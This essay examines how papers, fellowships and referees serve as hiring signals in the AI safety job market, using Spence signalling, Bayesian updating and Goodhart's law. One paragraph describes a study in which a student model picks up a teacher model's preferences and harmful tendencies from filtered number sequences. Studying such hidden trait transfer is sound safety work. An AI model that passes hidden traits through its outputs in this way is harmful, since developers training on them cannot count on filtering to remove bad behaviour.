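# Research output as a hiring credential in AI safety

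## The AI safety job market and the research that applicants show

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings and look for training methods that make them behave as intended. Its governance researchers work on laws, standards and company policies. Many more people want these jobs than get them, and newcomers often do research before they are hired. They write papers and forum posts, publish code, or join fellowships. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research programme, usually three to six months long, in which a newcomer works under an established researcher, the mentor. Research output is anything this work produces that others can inspect. It can also be a credential, which employers use to judge abilities they cannot observe directly.

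### Who hires

The main employers are the safety teams of AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; nonprofit research groups such as METR and Redwood Research; government bodies, especially the UK AI Security Institute; and think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Universities also hire. Weronika Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) gives some idea of how many jobs each type of employer offers. It covers three years of AI safety and security listings, up to March 2026, on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. AI companies placed 645 listings, including 253 from Anthropic. Another 440 came from 53 non-governmental organisations, 386 from public institutions (more than half of them from the UK institute) and 229 from universities. Żurek did not categorise the rest, many of which came from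 small companies.

The board tags each posting with the main skills it requires, and research is the most common tag, at 43% of all postings. The share is 86% at universities, 47% at non-governmental organisations, and 37% at AI companies, where information security and software engineering are both more common. It is under 9% for leadership roles. These figures are rough, since organisations fill many posts without advertising and the tags leave out secondary skills.

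Research output probably matters to more applicants than the tags suggest, because the programmes that lead into the field ask for it. Żurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) that fellowships select strongly for research skills, but people who want to run operations or build organisations also need the contacts and familiarity with the field that fellowships provide.

### From course to job

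People usually enter the field through a series of programmes, each harder to get into than the last. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, begins with a five-day and a six-day course at BlueDot, a nonprofit that trains newcomers. Next is ARENA, a one-month bootcamp in the engineering behind language models, which people can also work through on their own. The guide then suggests a part-time, unpaid, online research programme such as SPAR, where a small team works under a mentor towards a first strong result. People may need more than one round of this before moving on to a full-time fellowship such as MATS, a large programme based mainly in Berkeley and London, and then to a job. The guide's median estimate for the whole transition is a year or more.

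Applicants need research output well before the last step. The guide's author believes, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. MATS (2026), in its call for summer applicants, says that prior machine-learning experience is helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics or policy research. Both statements can be true, because a programme may require no papers and still mostly accept people who have them.

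People applying for AI governance jobs can also produce research through fellowships. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes a three-month programme in which each participant chooses a research project. Fellows in Pivotal's nine-week London programme typically produce a paper or a policy brief (Pivotal, 2026). Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and OpenAI scheduled a pilot for September 2026 to February 2027. These fellowships give a company several months to observe people it might later hire.

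In practice, people do not move through these steps so neatly. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles of people from nine late-stage fellowships. Only 12% had done another fellowship first, and 11% did another afterwards, although none of the nine is meant to be much more senior than the others. Clay adds that people often leave less selective programmes off their profiles, so the 12% figure is probably too low.

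### What an applicant can show

The kinds of output differ in how much work they take, who checks them and how soon they become public. The table gives typical cases.

| Output | Cost to the applicant | Outside review | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Months of work, often by a team | Anonymous reviewers; leading venues reject most submissions | Decision some months after submission |
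| Workshop paper | Weeks to months; early results are acceptable | Lighter review with a lower bar | Decision usually within weeks |
| Preprint | As much as the paper it contains | None beyond basic screening | Public within days |
| Forum post | Hours to weeks | Readers' votes and comments, after publication | Public the same day |
| Code | A weekend to many months | None, though anyone can run it | Public the same day |
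| Fellowship project | Two months to a year, usually full-time | The mentor, and sometimes programme reviewers | Ready when the programme ends |

One project can produce several kinds of output. A fellow may describe early findings on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, then release a preprint and the code, and later submit the paper to a conference. Fellowship projects can also be assessed before they are finished. During the first phase of MATS, fellows write a research plan and present a poster. Reviewers who do not know whose work they are reading use these to help decide who gets a funded extension of six to twelve months. About three-quarters of fellows continue.

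The *Roadmap* ranks written output by its value to a career. Forum posts and preprints come lowest, then papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, then papers at one of the leading three (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS). A workshop paper counts for less than one in the main programme, and a first author gets more credit than the others. This ranking is one author's judgement, not a survey of employers, whose own statements can differ from it. The order reflects how hard it is to get past the reviewers, not what the work found. Outsiders can quickly recognise and judge acceptance at a known conference, but to judge a forum post they have to read it and know the subject.

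Some applicants can also pay for help producing a result that employers will recognise. Algoverse charges tuition for its main research programme, and a reader commenting on the *Roadmap* put the price at about $3,000 and the chance of a NeurIPS workshop paper at about 70%. Algoverse's founder replied that the fees cover mentoring, advice and computing, that its papers face the same bar as everyone else's, and that its separate AI safety fellowship is free. The founder also argued that such programmes reach students university laboratories would never have taken. If so, a workshop paper may be evidence of either talent or good coaching, and an employer cannot tell which from the CV entry alone.

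### How many people compete

Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. Roughly 1,100 people worked at AI safety organisations in 2025, though that figure excludes many researchers in universities and in companies that do not use the AI safety label. Some fellows attend more than one programme and some already have jobs to return to, so there will be fewer new job-seekers than fellows, but still many for a field of this size.

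Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek. Pivotal reports an acceptance rate of about 3% for itself and 1–5% for similar programmes. Anthropic's fellowship accepted 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025.

MATS has the longest public record. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows, and its *Summer 2025* page lists 98. These figures imply that the number of applicants rose from about a hundred to more than two thousand while places tripled. The 4.3% rate includes everyone who entered the first stage; about 7% of those who completed all stages got in. A year later, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 2,210 completed applications for about 120 offers, or 5.4%.

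Acceptance rates make an applicant's odds look worse than they are, because people apply to several programmes and need only one offer. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by an applicant who had a first-author preprint on automated planning and two mathematics papers, one of them accepted by a journal. Eight of the nine MATS research groups listed rejected the applicant, as did two other fellowships, but the ninth group made an offer.

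Competition for permanent jobs is similar. Hiring managers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described hundreds of applications for single roles, and one organisation had 670 for a special projects post. Reviewers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate. They can't read a paper in that time, but they can see where it appeared and who the first author is.

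### Why supervisors are the limit

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the main obstacle to growth for technical organisations is a lack of senior people to supervise new staff. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the guidance gets worse. More money for salaries does not remove that limit, and more applicants only mean more applications to read. An organisation with little supervision to spare therefore looks for people who need almost none. It turns away juniors who might have done well with a year of help, including some who would have become supervisors themselves.

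Other sources support this. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on ten or more hiring managers, who had most trouble finding people who could lead work on their own from the start. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says research management is a substantial bottleneck because people drawn to the field generally want to do research rather than manage it. It adds that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. A newcomer who spends two years publishing papers is preparing for a research role, the kind that already attracts the most candidates.

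Teichman's study synthesises interview impressions and contains no measurements. Żurek reaches the same conclusion but relies heavily on what MATS publishes, so the two should not count as independent confirmation. However, MATS trains junior researchers and has no obvious interest in announcing that the field struggles to absorb them. Teichman also found exceptions at some large organisations, which had people free to supervise but could not get approval for new posts.

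AI safety organisations lack long-term supervision for employees, but there is no general shortage of researchers willing to mentor. For summer 2025, 115 prospective mentors applied to MATS, and the programme ran with 57. Guiding a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years.

AI tools may be making matters worse for juniors. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

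All this makes the hiring decision more important. The employer has to judge whether someone will work well with little help, and a finished paper is only partial evidence of that, especially if a mentor chose the question and four co-authors shared the work.

### Three reasons to choose a project

A newcomer might pick a project to convince an employer, to learn a skill, or to reduce risk from AI. The skill might be training a model, or the harder one that researchers call research taste, which is the ability to choose promising questions and scope projects well without constant guidance. The result itself might reduce risk, for instance by exposing a flaw that developers can then fix.

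A project by fellows at Anthropic could serve all three purposes. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, though the numbers contained no reference to owls. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, even after rigorous filtering, but only when both had the same base model. Running such an experiment gives applicants practice in training and comparing models, and employers are likely to remember the result. The result also matters for safety, because developers who train new models on the output of older ones cannot count on filtering to remove a bad trait.

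Suppose an applicant takes the finished code, replaces owls with foxes and runs it on a pair of models already known to show the effect. The write-up might still be accepted at a workshop and listed on a CV, even though the applicant would learn little from the work and developers would learn nothing new.

Some advice to newcomers treats the first and third reasons as nearly the same. In *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher*, a doctoral student in AI governance compares the beginner to an entrepreneur whose customers are the wider research community. The student argues that beginners don't yet know which work will have an impact, so they should produce work that people they respect want to read. This is sensible advice if those people reward work for its value, but not if they reward what they can check in a few minutes, since the fox paper would then do nearly as well as the owl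 paper.

This raises the questions of how well research output predicts an applicant's job performance and whether the wish to be hired changes which research gets done. Answering the first does not settle the second. Papers could predict performance very well even if applicants chose topics that were safe for their careers, or predict almost nothing even if people studied exactly what they would have studied anyway.

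## Theory: when a paper tells an employer something

Employers want to know how well an applicant will do the job, but can only see what the applicant has done so far. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, usually with education as the example, and the same reasoning applies to papers. In theory, how much a paper tells an employer depends mainly on how much harder it is for a weak applicant to produce than for a strong one, but theory alone can't establish how informative AI safety papers are.

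### Spence's model

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage before knowing what the worker can do and may not find out for some time. Asking applicants doesn't help, because weak ones would also claim to be good. People who trade regularly can lose their reputation by lying, but most people apply for jobs too rarely to build one.

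In economics, a signal is an action that informs others about hidden ability because it involves less expense, time or unpleasantness for able people than for others. Spence's idea was that signals can substitute for reputation. If a qualification is easier for able people to get than for others, having it is evidence of ability, even if it teaches nothing.

The model has two groups of workers. Each worker in the first group is worth 1 unit to the employer and each worker in the second is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education y costs a worker in the first group y units and a worker in the second y/2. Education doesn't make either group more productive.

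1. The employer guesses that anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, belongs to the abler group. It offers those people a wage of 2 and everyone else a wage of 1.
2. Given that offer, nobody has a reason to choose any level except zero or exactly y*. Any other amount costs effort and brings no extra pay.
3. A member of the less able group who reaches y* ends up with 2 − y*, compared with 1 for doing nothing. They stay out if y* is above 1.
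4. A member of the abler group who reaches y* ends up with 2 − y*/2, also compared with 1. They get the education if y* is below 2.
5. For any y* between 1 and 2, then, only the abler group gets the education. The employer hires them, finds that the guess was right, and makes the same offer to the next applicants.

Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the signal separates the two groups and nobody who sees the results has a reason to change what they do. This can happen even if applicants don't think of themselves as signalling, as long as they respond to what employers pay for.

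If education took both groups the same money and effort, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A qualification also has to be easier to get for people with the ability that the particular job needs, so it can be a good signal for one job and a useless one for another. For example, a machine-learning paper may come more easily to people who are good at running experiments, but not to people who are good at managing researchers.

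Signalling can also be wasteful. A requirement of 1.9 sorts people no better than a requirement of 1.1, but the able spend more to meet it. Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If the groups are equally large and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less able get 1, and the able get 2 but spend more than 0.5 on the signal, which leaves them with less than 1.5.

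Some requirements persist even though meeting them tells the employer nothing about ability. Suppose the employer believes that anyone below the required level, y*, is certainly from the less able group, and that people at or above it are a mixture of both groups. If the groups are of equal size and y* is below 0.5, everyone complies, because they would lose more in wages by refusing than they would save in effort. The employer never meets an able person who refused, so nothing contradicts its belief. Similarly, an AI safety organisation that never hires people without papers can't find out how well they would have done.

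### How many papers an employer has to ask for

The same logic applies to papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job is worth 4 units more to an applicant than their next-best option, and that everyone who meets the employer's requirement gets it. Writing a paper takes an able applicant 2 units of effort and a weaker one 6. If the employer asks for one paper, the able applicant gains 2 units by writing it and the weaker one would lose 2. Only able applicants write one, so requiring a single paper is enough to identify them.

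Now suppose new tools halve the effort of writing a paper, to 1 for able applicants and 3 for the others. One paper is then worth writing for both groups, so the employer can't use it to tell them apart. If the employer asks for two papers, the total effort is 2 and 6 again, and only the able applicants comply. The employer learns exactly what it used to learn from one paper, and able applicants write twice as much for the same total effort.

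The table adds cases in which the tools help weaker applicants more.

| Cost of a paper to an able applicant | Cost to a weaker applicant | Smallest requirement that separates them | Total cost to an able applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | One paper | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | Two papers | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | Three papers | 3 |
| 1 | 1.2 | None | – |
| 1 | 1 | None | – |

In the third row, each paper takes an able applicant half the effort it did at the start, yet getting the job takes more effort overall. In the last row, a paper takes both groups the same effort, so weaker applicants would write as many papers as able ones would. Papers stop working as a signal slightly before that point, because applicants can't submit a fraction of a paper. If a paper takes able applicants 1 unit of effort and weaker applicants 1.2, writing three papers is still worthwhile for weaker applicants, and writing four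 leaves able applicants with nothing to gain.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) derives the result in the third row more generally. In its model, the employer sees a finished piece of work, such as a written application, but not how the applicant made it. AI saves weaker applicants more effort, so they start using it sooner. Over some range, improving the work can then take a weaker applicant with AI less effort than an able applicant without it. In that range, a slightly better application doesn't show that the applicant is more able, so able applicants have to do something much more impressive to stand out. If the extra effort outweighs the value of recognition to them, both groups may submit the same thing and get the same assessment.

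Vaccari also gives the employer a second source of evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. The model assumes that able people have a bigger advantage over weaker applicants in the trial than in the written work. The easiest way for them to prove themselves is therefore to do as much of the trial as the employer can offer and use written work only for any proof still missing. In the invented example, a trial that would take a weaker applicant 4 units of effort would be enough by itself, and the employer could stop asking for papers. A shorter trial, taking them 3 units, would leave only 1 for papers to cover. Trials take supervisors' time, though, and most AI safety organisations have little to spare.

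Losing a written signal can make hiring far less meritocratic when employers have nothing to replace it with. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates a version of Spence's model for a labour market with written applications, and finds this effect when it simulates the same market with no way to signal.

### What the employer should conclude

Spence's two groups separate perfectly, but in practice some suitable people have never written a paper and some unsuitable people have. An employer can still use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a paper should change its opinion of a candidate.

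Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of applicants are suitable for a job. Papers are held by 80% of the suitable and 20% of the rest. The probability that an applicant with a paper is suitable is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 20 are suitable, and 16 of those have papers. Of the 80 unsuitable applicants, 16 also have papers. Half of the 32 applicants with papers are therefore suitable, so knowing that an applicant has a paper raises the probability that they are suitable from 20% to 50%.

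If papers become easier to get and 60% of the unsuitable applicants have one, 16 suitable applicants still have papers, but so do 48 unsuitable ones. A paper then raises the probability that an applicant is suitable only from 20% to 25%. An employer that interviews everyone with a paper has to see 64 people instead of 32 to find the same 16, and it still misses the four suitable people without papers.

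The strength of a paper as evidence that an applicant is suitable depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of suitable applicants who have papers divided by the share of unsuitable applicants who do. If 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones have papers, the ratio is 4. If 60% of unsuitable applicants have them, it falls to about 1.3. Polish and technical sophistication don't strengthen the evidence if unsuitable applicants can produce equally impressive papers.

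The starting probability matters as well. Suppose a fellowship selects its members so well that half of them are suitable. A paper with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability that a fellow is suitable from 50% to 80%, but one with a ratio of 1.3 raises it only to about 57%. When almost every fellow finishes with a paper, an employer learns more from a fellow's acceptance into the programme than from the paper they wrote there.

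Employers don't observe these percentages and have to estimate them from earlier hires. In Spence's model, employers correct wrong beliefs as they see how new workers turn out. An organisation that hires three researchers a year gets little feedback, and could keep treating a paper as strong evidence for years after papers became easy to produce.

### Signal or skill

On the human-capital view, doing the work for a paper makes people more productive, whereas the argument so far has assumed that it leaves their ability unchanged. Someone who has run a set of experiments, found out why half of them failed and explained the rest in writing may be a better researcher than they were six months earlier. Employers would then be right to prefer people who have written a paper, even if anyone could have written it with the same effort.

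The same project can both build a researcher's skill and signal ability they already had. Spence's example leaves out learning for simplicity, but education can still be a signal if it also raises productivity somewhat. If it raises productivity enough relative to its cost, though, everyone will get a lot of it, and it may no longer distinguish anybody.

Both views predict that people with papers do better at work, so finding that they do doesn't settle which view is right. One useful test would compare equally skilled people with and without the credential. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared American workers who had barely passed the exams required for a diploma with workers who had barely failed. Workers only a few marks apart have almost the same skill, so any difference in earnings should come from the diploma itself. Martorell and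 Clark (2010), an earlier version with the same title, used data from Florida and Texas and found little effect. The combined estimates ruled out an earnings gain of more than five or six percent.

Researchers could compare authors whose papers a conference narrowly accepted with authors whose papers it narrowly rejected. If the accepted authors got more job offers but were no better at their jobs, that would be evidence that employers were responding to the acceptance itself. The comparison wouldn't measure the full signalling value of writing a paper, because rejected authors can still show employers a preprint.

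Testing for learning requires the opposite comparison, between people who look the same to employers but have had different amounts of practice. A fellowship could allow this by allocating some places by lottery among equally qualified applicants. Employers would then assess those who won places and those who didn't, without seeing the fellowship or its output on anyone's CV. If the fellows performed better, that would be evidence that they had learned from the fellowship.

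*Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2021) uses changes in Norway's compulsory schooling laws to separate the effects of skill and signalling on wages. Employers who don't know that a law kept someone in school longer pay for the extra schooling as if the person had chosen it, so wages reflect both signalling and skill. Employers who do know can discount the signal and pay only for the skill. Comparing the two cases, the paper attributes 70% of the individual's return to schooling to higher productivity and 30% to signalling. These figures are for general schooling decades ago, so the split for a six-month research project could be quite different.

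If papers only signal ability, a funder who pays for more of them through fellowships changes who gets the existing jobs and perhaps helps employers choose better, but doesn't produce more good researchers. If fellows learn from the work, the field gains even from those who aren't hired straight away.

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models early-career work that both demonstrates skill and builds it. AI tools can separate these two functions, because workers can buy AI output that employers can't distinguish from their own. Before AI, people work harder than they would if employers could see their ability directly, because they have to stay ahead of less able workers. Once AI output is for sale, less able workers buy some of what they submit, so they work less and build less skill. Their purchases can also force the most able to work even harder. When output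 is valuable only as a signal, as with coursework, and employers can still tell workers apart in equilibrium, nobody gains from being able to buy it. Useful research is different, because others benefit from a correct result however its author produced it.

### Co-authors, mentors and referees

Most AI safety fellows write papers with coauthors, so an employer has to figure out what each author contributed to a single piece of work. Spence's model doesn't include this problem.

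A paper is weaker evidence about each author when it has more authors. Suppose 20% of newcomers are suitable for a research job, teams form at random, and a team produces a paper if and only if at least one member is suitable. These assumptions are invented and make success unrealistically certain. Someone who produces a paper alone must then be suitable. With two authors, the probability that any particular one is suitable falls to 56%, and with four it falls to 34%. If a mentor can rescue every project, all teams publish and the probability is 20%, the same as for any newcomer.

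A mentor can make a paper weaker evidence of a fellow's ability without writing any of it. Newcomers find it difficult to choose a good question, notice a flawed experiment early and know which results reviewers will care about, and a mentor can do these things for them. A paper from a well-supervised project may therefore show that a fellow can carry out a plan, but not whether they could have made one.

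Employers who can't tell who did what on a co-authored paper may rely on their expectations. *Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, 2017) found that male academics received tenure at about the same rate whether they wrote alone or with others, but women were less likely to receive it the more they co-authored. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern among academic economists even after accounting for the quality of their work.

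Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a model by Onuchic and Ray in which observers believe that one partner usually brings the better ideas, and give that partner more of the credit. The other partner then has a reason to keep their best ideas for solo projects, so fewer of them go into the joint work. The effect is stronger in careers where reputation matters a lot compared with the direct value of the project, as it probably does for newcomers looking for a first job. A paper can also help one team member's reputation more than another's, as *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (2023) points out, and the members may disagree about whether to release it.

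A referee who watched the project can supply much of the information missing from the author list. The mentor, for example, knows who proposed the decisive experiment and who needed daily help. If a referee strongly recommends 80% of suitable fellows and 20% of the others, a strong recommendation raises the probability that a fellow on the four-author paper is suitable from 34% to about 67%. If the referee recommends everyone equally strongly, the probability stays at 34%.

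The employer also needs a reason to believe the referee. Spence's applicants were in the job market too rarely to build a reputation, but a mentor may recommend people to the same few organisations every year. Overpraising one fellow makes the mentor's next recommendation less credible, but only if employers know the mentor and remember how earlier recommendations turned out. An honest letter therefore helps a fellow less if the mentor is new to the field.

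### A model of research assistants competing for fixed places

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) combines recommendation letters, AI tools and competition in a model of pre-doctoral research assistants. These are graduates, mostly in economics, who work for a professor for perhaps two years before applying for a PhD. They often earn well below what they could in finance or technology, and accept this partly in the hope of a strong recommendation. Wang attributes the growth of these jobs to the difficulty of predicting research ability from ordinary PhD applications.

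The model has three stages. Professors first decide how much to invest in AI and how many assistants to hire. Some want as many papers as possible, while others would rather produce a few excellent ones. Each assistant then works for one period. Assistants are of high or low ability, which only they know, and the professor can't directly observe how hard they work. At the end the professor sends a good or bad letter to admissions committees, which want the most able students and have a fixed number of places.

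Professors in the model have reasons to write dishonest letters. Praising a weak assistant could improve the laboratory's placement record, and a lukewarm letter might keep a strong assistant for another year. Because professors stay after their assistants leave at the end of one period, they have a future reputation to consider. They write honest letters only if that reputation is worth more to them than the gains from dishonesty.

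Wang then assumes that AI becomes more productive for everybody. A professor who uses it fully can help an assistant produce more impressive work and overtake others in the ranking, whatever the other professors do. So they all use it, and more assistants end up with good letters. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 places. With 200 good letters, each gives a 50% chance of admission, and with 400, each gives a 25% chance. Wang describes this as an arms race, because each professor gains by producing more but together they can't create more places.

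The conclusion that assistants and professors all end up worse off is less secure. If the number of places is fixed, the same number of assistants get in as before. Those who would have had a good letter face worse odds, while some of those who wouldn't have had one gain a chance. Wang also argues that assistants' pay, net of effort, must fall when their odds of admission do. But the model's condition for taking the job implies the opposite, because assistants accept low pay for the chance of admission and need better pay or easier work if that chance shrinks. The arms race can still waste effort, but how much depends on how much effort the extra research takes and whether it is useful to others.

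AI also changes what a professor can honestly put in a letter. Wang distinguishes routine tasks, such as cleaning data and running standard analyses, from novel ones, such as forming a hypothesis or designing an experiment. As AI improves at routine tasks, an assistant who makes little effort can produce the same clean code as one who works hard, which Wang calls "effort laundering". The likelihood ratio for routine work approaches 1, so a professor has to judge assistants on novel work alone to stay credible. This holds only if AI can't do the novel tasks by itself. If it can also suggest the hypothesis, the professor has to watch how the assistant works, for instance by asking them to explain their choices aloud.

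An AI safety fellowship resembles this setting. Fellows also rely on recommendations from their supervisors. The shortage of supervisors keeps the number of permanent jobs nearly fixed in the short run, so an extra paper from every fellow would not create more jobs.

Over several years, AI safety resembles Wang's model less closely. Some fellows become supervisors or start organisations, which creates places that the model doesn't allow for. In the model, the number of papers grows because better tools let the same assistants produce more. AI safety fellowships have also been admitting more people, so the number of papers would rise even if each fellow's productivity stayed the same.

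AI companies that run their own fellowships don't need to infer ability from a letter, because their staff have watched the fellows work. This is closer to Vaccari's supervised trial than to Wang's contest between letters. An outside employer has to rely on the mentor, who may have known the fellow for three months, while Wang's professors have two years.

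## Theory: how a hiring credential can change the choice of project

In Spence's model, people choose only how much education to get. Researchers also choose what to study, and the project most likely to produce a paper may not be the one that would teach them most or do most to reduce risk from AI.

### A choice between two projects

Suppose an applicant has six months and can take on one of two projects. All the numbers are invented. Project A extends a known result and yields a paper with probability 0.8. Its learning and impact together are worth 4 units. Project B asks a harder question, yields a paper with probability 0.3 and is worth 9. The 4 and the 9 already allow for the chance of failure, but they leave out what a paper would do for the applicant's job prospects. If that is worth V, the totals are

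A: 0.8V + 4

B: 0.3V + 9.

The applicant does better with A when 0.5V > 5, meaning a paper is worth more than 10 units to them. Suppose a job is worth 80 units more than their next-best option and a paper raises their chance of getting it by 25 percentage points. Then V is 20, A is worth 20 and B is worth 15. The applicant therefore chooses A, but without the job market they would have chosen B, which produces 5 more units of learning and impact.

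Even an applicant who wants the job only to reduce risk from AI makes the same calculation and chooses A. But if they get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had, the field loses 5 units and gains nothing.

### Working for a reputation

V can be large even if nobody offers a reward for papers. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) explains why with a model in which a worker's output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. Unlike Spence's applicants, workers don't know their own ability at first. There are no bonuses, and the wage in each period equals what employers expect the worker to produce. Workers still make an effort, because good output now leads employers to expect more of them and pay them more later. Economists call this motive a career concern.

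The effort doesn't mislead employers, because they expect it and allow for it. Suppose they expect 3 units of effort from everyone. When they see an output of 10, they subtract 3 and attribute the other 7 to ability and luck. If the same worker had put in only 1 unit, the output would have been 8, and employers would have attributed only 5 to ability and luck. Everyone therefore puts in 3 units to avoid looking worse than they are, even though this doesn't make anyone look better.

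Career concerns are strongest at the start of a career. If ability and luck vary equally, a worker's first output gets half the weight in employers' estimate of their ability. After ten outputs, each gets one-eleventh. A newcomer's first paper can therefore shift an employer's estimate much more than an established researcher's eleventh. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the model and leaves its results qualitatively unchanged.

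In Holmström's analysis, career concerns can help or hurt the firm, depending on how well the projects that build a manager's reputation match the ones that make money. In the invented example the match is poor, because project A is better for the applicant's reputation and project B is better in every other way.

### Work that employers can't measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. This might make teachers work harder, but it might also lead them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, and more on the basic skills the test measures.

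The right reward for the measured task therefore depends on what that task displaces. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula comes to

reward = B₁ − d × B₂,

where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and d is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra hour of measured work displaces. If both kinds of work are worth 10 an hour and d is one half, the employer should pay 5 for the measured task. If d is 1, the employer should pay nothing extra for it. The two tasks can also help each other, which makes d negative, and then the reward should be more than 10.

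Their first proposition concerns a builder whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how careful it is. If the work is worthless without care, the client should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. This assumes the builder will willingly do some good work without a bonus, which is plausible for people who want to work on AI safety.

For a fellow, the paper is the measured task. The unmeasured tasks include checking whether a result holds on other models, learning a method that the current paper doesn't need, and dropping a question that turned out not to matter. A flat stipend seems to follow the advice to the builder's client, since it doesn't tie pay to the paper. But the fellow is also working to impress future employers, and the fellowship can't stop them from rewarding papers. One employer can't change much by ignoring papers if its applicants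 are also applying to nine others that count them.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A safety team could give newcomers well-defined experiments and leave open-ended questions to permanent staff. This would protect the open-ended questions, but newcomers would get no practice at them.

Some people in AI safety think the most valuable work is hard for employers to assess. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* argues that the most important technical problems tend to have this drawback, so working on them brings less funding, less mentorship and fewer research positions. It suggests also doing some work that is easier to assess. That is one writer's view of which problems matter, and the suggestion works only if the easier-to-assess work leaves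 enough time for the important problems.

### What happens to the credential

When applicants pick projects for their chance of a paper, papers also become weaker evidence of ability. Suppose that able applicants get a paper from project B 45% of the time and weaker ones 15%, while for project A the rates are 90% and 70%. With equal numbers of able and weaker applicants, these average to the 0.3 and 0.8 above. Able applicants are then 3 times as likely as weaker ones to get a paper from B, but only about 1.3 times as likely to get one from A. If employers can't tell the projects apart, each applicant who switches from B to A makes all applicants' papers less convincing.

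This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

- Regressional: choosing people by an imperfect measure also means choosing them for luck. If skill and luck vary equally, only half of the gap between an outstanding publication record and an average one reflects skill. Nobody has changed their behaviour, and an employer can correct for the luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a basketball team by height alone, and says it seems the easiest variant to beat.
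- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. People with two papers may be better researchers than people with none, but someone with twelve papers in a year may have joined a lot of large teams.
- Causal: someone acts on the measure without changing what it was supposed to measure. A fellowship could hire an editor to polish every submission, which would get more papers accepted but not make the fellows better at research.
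- Adversarial: people with goals of their own respond to the measure. One form is the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The choice between A and B is closest to the cobra effect. Manheim and Garrabrant write the person's new goal as the old goal plus the employer's measure, which is how the totals for A and B work. The person then finds a cause of high scores that the employer had assumed was constant, in this case how easy the project is. The applicant can do this honestly, since A produces a real paper with a correct result.

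The damage this does depends partly on how far the measure can drift from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps between measure and goal are fairly common. If publication records differ from ability mainly through ordinary luck, demanding ever longer records eventually stops helping employers. But if a few people have found ways to produce many papers with little skill, demanding longer records could select those people.

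Research can also change without anybody choosing projects strategically. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) points out that people often treat the number of papers as a measure of quality, especially for early-career researchers, who haven't had time to collect citations. In its model, researchers who take more care produce fewer papers, so those who publish quickly get the jobs, train the next generation and spread their habits. However, *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) notes that researchers can lengthen their CVs by collaborating more, without lowering quality. If four people put their names on each other's papers, each has four times as many papers, though the field produces no more than before.

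### What would make the applicant choose B

The table keeps V at 20 except for the person with a secure job.

| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant needs a job | 20 | 15 | A |
| Applicant has a secure job, so V is 2 | 5.6 | 9.6 | B |
| Employer values B's paper twice as much as A's | 20 | 21 | B |
| Employer gives a good failed attempt 60% of the credit for a paper | 22.4 | 23.4 | B |

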